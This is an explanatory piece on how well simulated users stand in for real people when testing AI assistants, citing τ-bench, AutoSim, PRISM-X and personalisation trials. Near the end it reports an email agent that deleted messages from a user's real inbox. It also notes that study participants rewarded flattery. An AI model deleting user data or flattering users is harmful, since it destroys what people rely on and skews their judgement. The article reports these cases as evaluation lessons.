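| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Dou and colleagues attribute such differences to developers training language models to be assistants, not users. Simulated customers also tend to cooperate when the agent makes a mistake. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and suggested what to do next.

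These habits change which failures show up in testing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They held the agent responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. Customers caused most of the failures in the human conversations, for instance through a misunderstanding or an incomplete answer. An assistant for the public has to cope with those mistakes, so a developer who saw only simulated failures might spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on checking what the customer meant.

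Simulated users also have unusually stable preferences. In LifeSim, for example, a user's long-term preferences stay the same across all scenarios. A real person may decide what they want only after seeing the options, or change their mind halfway through. The τ-bench comparisons cannot measure the effect of such changes, because the human participants were also following written instructions about what the customer wanted. The gap between simulated and real users could be larger when people pursue their own goals.

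### Making simulated users more realistic

A more detailed prompt can help, but not reliably. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, but also expressed too much uncertainty. The average gap between its success rates and those of people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

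Dou and colleagues gave the simulator a profile of a particular person's knowledge, preferences and writing style. Without a profile, the simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 15.5 for real students. With a profile and a limit on length, they wrote 23.5. But the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation they wanted to imitate, so someone testing an assistant on new users would not have that information.

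Simulators can also be trained on real conversations. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) did this for conversational search. They first trained a classifier to distinguish real messages from simulated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.85 with every prompt they tried. When they instead simulated users with a small model trained on real users' messages, the classifier scored 0.45, so it could no longer tell them apart.

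Training also removed most of the error in measured search quality. When real users' questions retrieved few relevant passages, tests with the prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the search results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompting for short messages reduced the overestimate to 0.087. With the trained simulator, the difference was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

Zhou and colleagues also tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with real customers, probably because the models had trouble following the instructions for their role. One introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues may have had a better result because they trained their simulator on the kind of conversation it had to imitate. Training a simulator this way for a personal assistant would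 require conversations from people using one, which would raise the privacy problems that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Does the ranking of assistants change?

If simulated users raised every assistant's score by the same amount, developers could still use them to choose the best assistant. The two τ-bench studies cannot show whether they do, because each tested only one agent with real people.

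An unrealistic simulated user can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Suppose a booking depends on three details, each volunteered independently, and one assistant never asks for any of them. If simulated users volunteer each detail 90% of the time, this assistant gets all three in 73% of tasks. If real people volunteer each detail half the time, it gets all three in only 12.5%. A second assistant asks for whatever is missing but makes some other mistake in 30% of tasks, so it succeeds in 70% with either kind of user. The first assistant therefore ranks higher in simulation, even though it does far worse with real people. iPrefBench avoids this problem because its simulated user volunteers nothing, although real users volunteer some details and don't always know the answer when asked.

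Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, and compared people's ratings with ratings of simulated conversations. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Giving the simulated users profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. But each correlation was based on 27 points, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or document types, so some of the agreement on maths may come from lower ratings on harder problems, whichever assistant was helping.

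Simulated users are less reliable for ranking systems that perform similarly. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants on writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a similar limit with 12 search systems. Their simulator's ranking agreed fairly well with one based on official human relevance judgements, but for the six closest systems on one of the datasets, the agreement was too weak to distinguish from chance.

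Some studies compare simulators with one another instead of with people. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), for example, help from a simulated person improved GPT-4.1's results whichever of four models played that person. The benefit therefore does not depend on one simulator, but all four might behave unrealistically in the same ways.

### Right on average, wrong about the individual

The comparison closest to personalisation comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which:

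- the original model
- a model whose instructions described the person
- a model trained on ratings from everyone
- a model trained on everyone's ratings that also adapted to the person's own.

GPT-4o then played each of the 530 people in the same experiment, using their profile.

The simulated users recovered the broad ranking of the four models, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. They also discussed different topics from real people, varied less from one another and were more influenced by the order of the answers. The profiles were two years old, so changes in people's preferences may explain some of the errors.

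A simulator can rank assistants correctly without predicting what any particular user prefers. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer assistant A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that picks A at random 60% of the time will reproduce the overall result, but on average it will match an individual's preference only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Such a simulator may be good enough for choosing one assistant for everyone, but not for testing whether an assistant suits each user, which is the purpose of personalisation.

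Simulated users are also unreliable when they rate the assistant. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey that people completed after each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more human than people did, by 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

People also disagreed with the program that checked the records. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. If these figures apply to the same conversations as the 63.6% success rate, people and the program disagreed nearly half the time. Either can be wrong, since the program may reject an acceptable solution and a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong order.

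### Trials with real people

Kirk and colleagues' experiment produced results that would be hard to get from simulated users. Participants preferred both specially trained models to the one that only had instructions describing the participant. But adapting a model to an individual's own ratings brought little benefit over training on everyone's. In a survey, participants were more favourable to assistants that ask about their preferences than to ones that infer them from chat history or demographics. They also rewarded flattery and attempts to build a relationship, so even real people's approval in a short trial may be a poor measure of long-term benefit.

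Researchers can also train an assistant on simulated people and then test it on real ones. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, did this for assistants that offer help without being asked. They simulated a week of daily activities for each of 1,000 invented people and labelled five kinds of preference:

- when to interrupt
- which goals to put first
- how much the assistant may do without permission
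- how it should phrase things
- how it should adapt to the surroundings.

A model trained on this data then adapted to each new user by using simple feedback to adjust its internal activity on the user's device, without retraining.

Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant with 34 people in scenarios resembling everyday phone use. The participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. This suggests that the model learned something useful about real people from simulated ones, even if the simulated ones were not realistic in every way.

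The trial is small, however. If each of 34 people names one favourite assistant, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Ratings can also rise over several sessions because people get used to an assistant. To separate familiarity from adaptation, researchers would need a comparison group that uses a non-adapting assistant for the same number of sessions.

### Evidence from everyday use

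Participants in these trials knew they were in a study, and a bad booking would not have spoiled their evening. Everyday use can reveal problems that a trial does not. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, worked well for weeks on a test inbox before it deleted messages from her real one.

Such evidence is hard for outside researchers to collect. Xuan and colleagues say that studies in people's daily lives are small because they are expensive and hard to organise. According to Duan and colleagues, privacy and ethical concerns limit the use of real data, and public records of conversations spanning several years and many situations are extremely scarce. The companies that run assistants have far more data, but their users may not have agreed to let researchers read it.

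Usage logs could show how often people correct an assistant or abandon a task, but both are ambiguous. A user who changes a booking from two people to five may be fixing the assistant's mistake or may have invited more friends. Someone who stops halfway through planning a trip may be frustrated or may already have the train time they needed. Xuan and colleagues point out that people who receive too many badly timed suggestions may start ignoring them or turn the feature off. A log that records only completed tasks would miss those users.

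Regret is even harder to see in a log, because users may never tell the assistant that they regret a purchase. In a diary study, researchers could ask users a week later whether they would make the same choice again. They would also have to ask about purchases users made without the assistant, since people regret some of those too.
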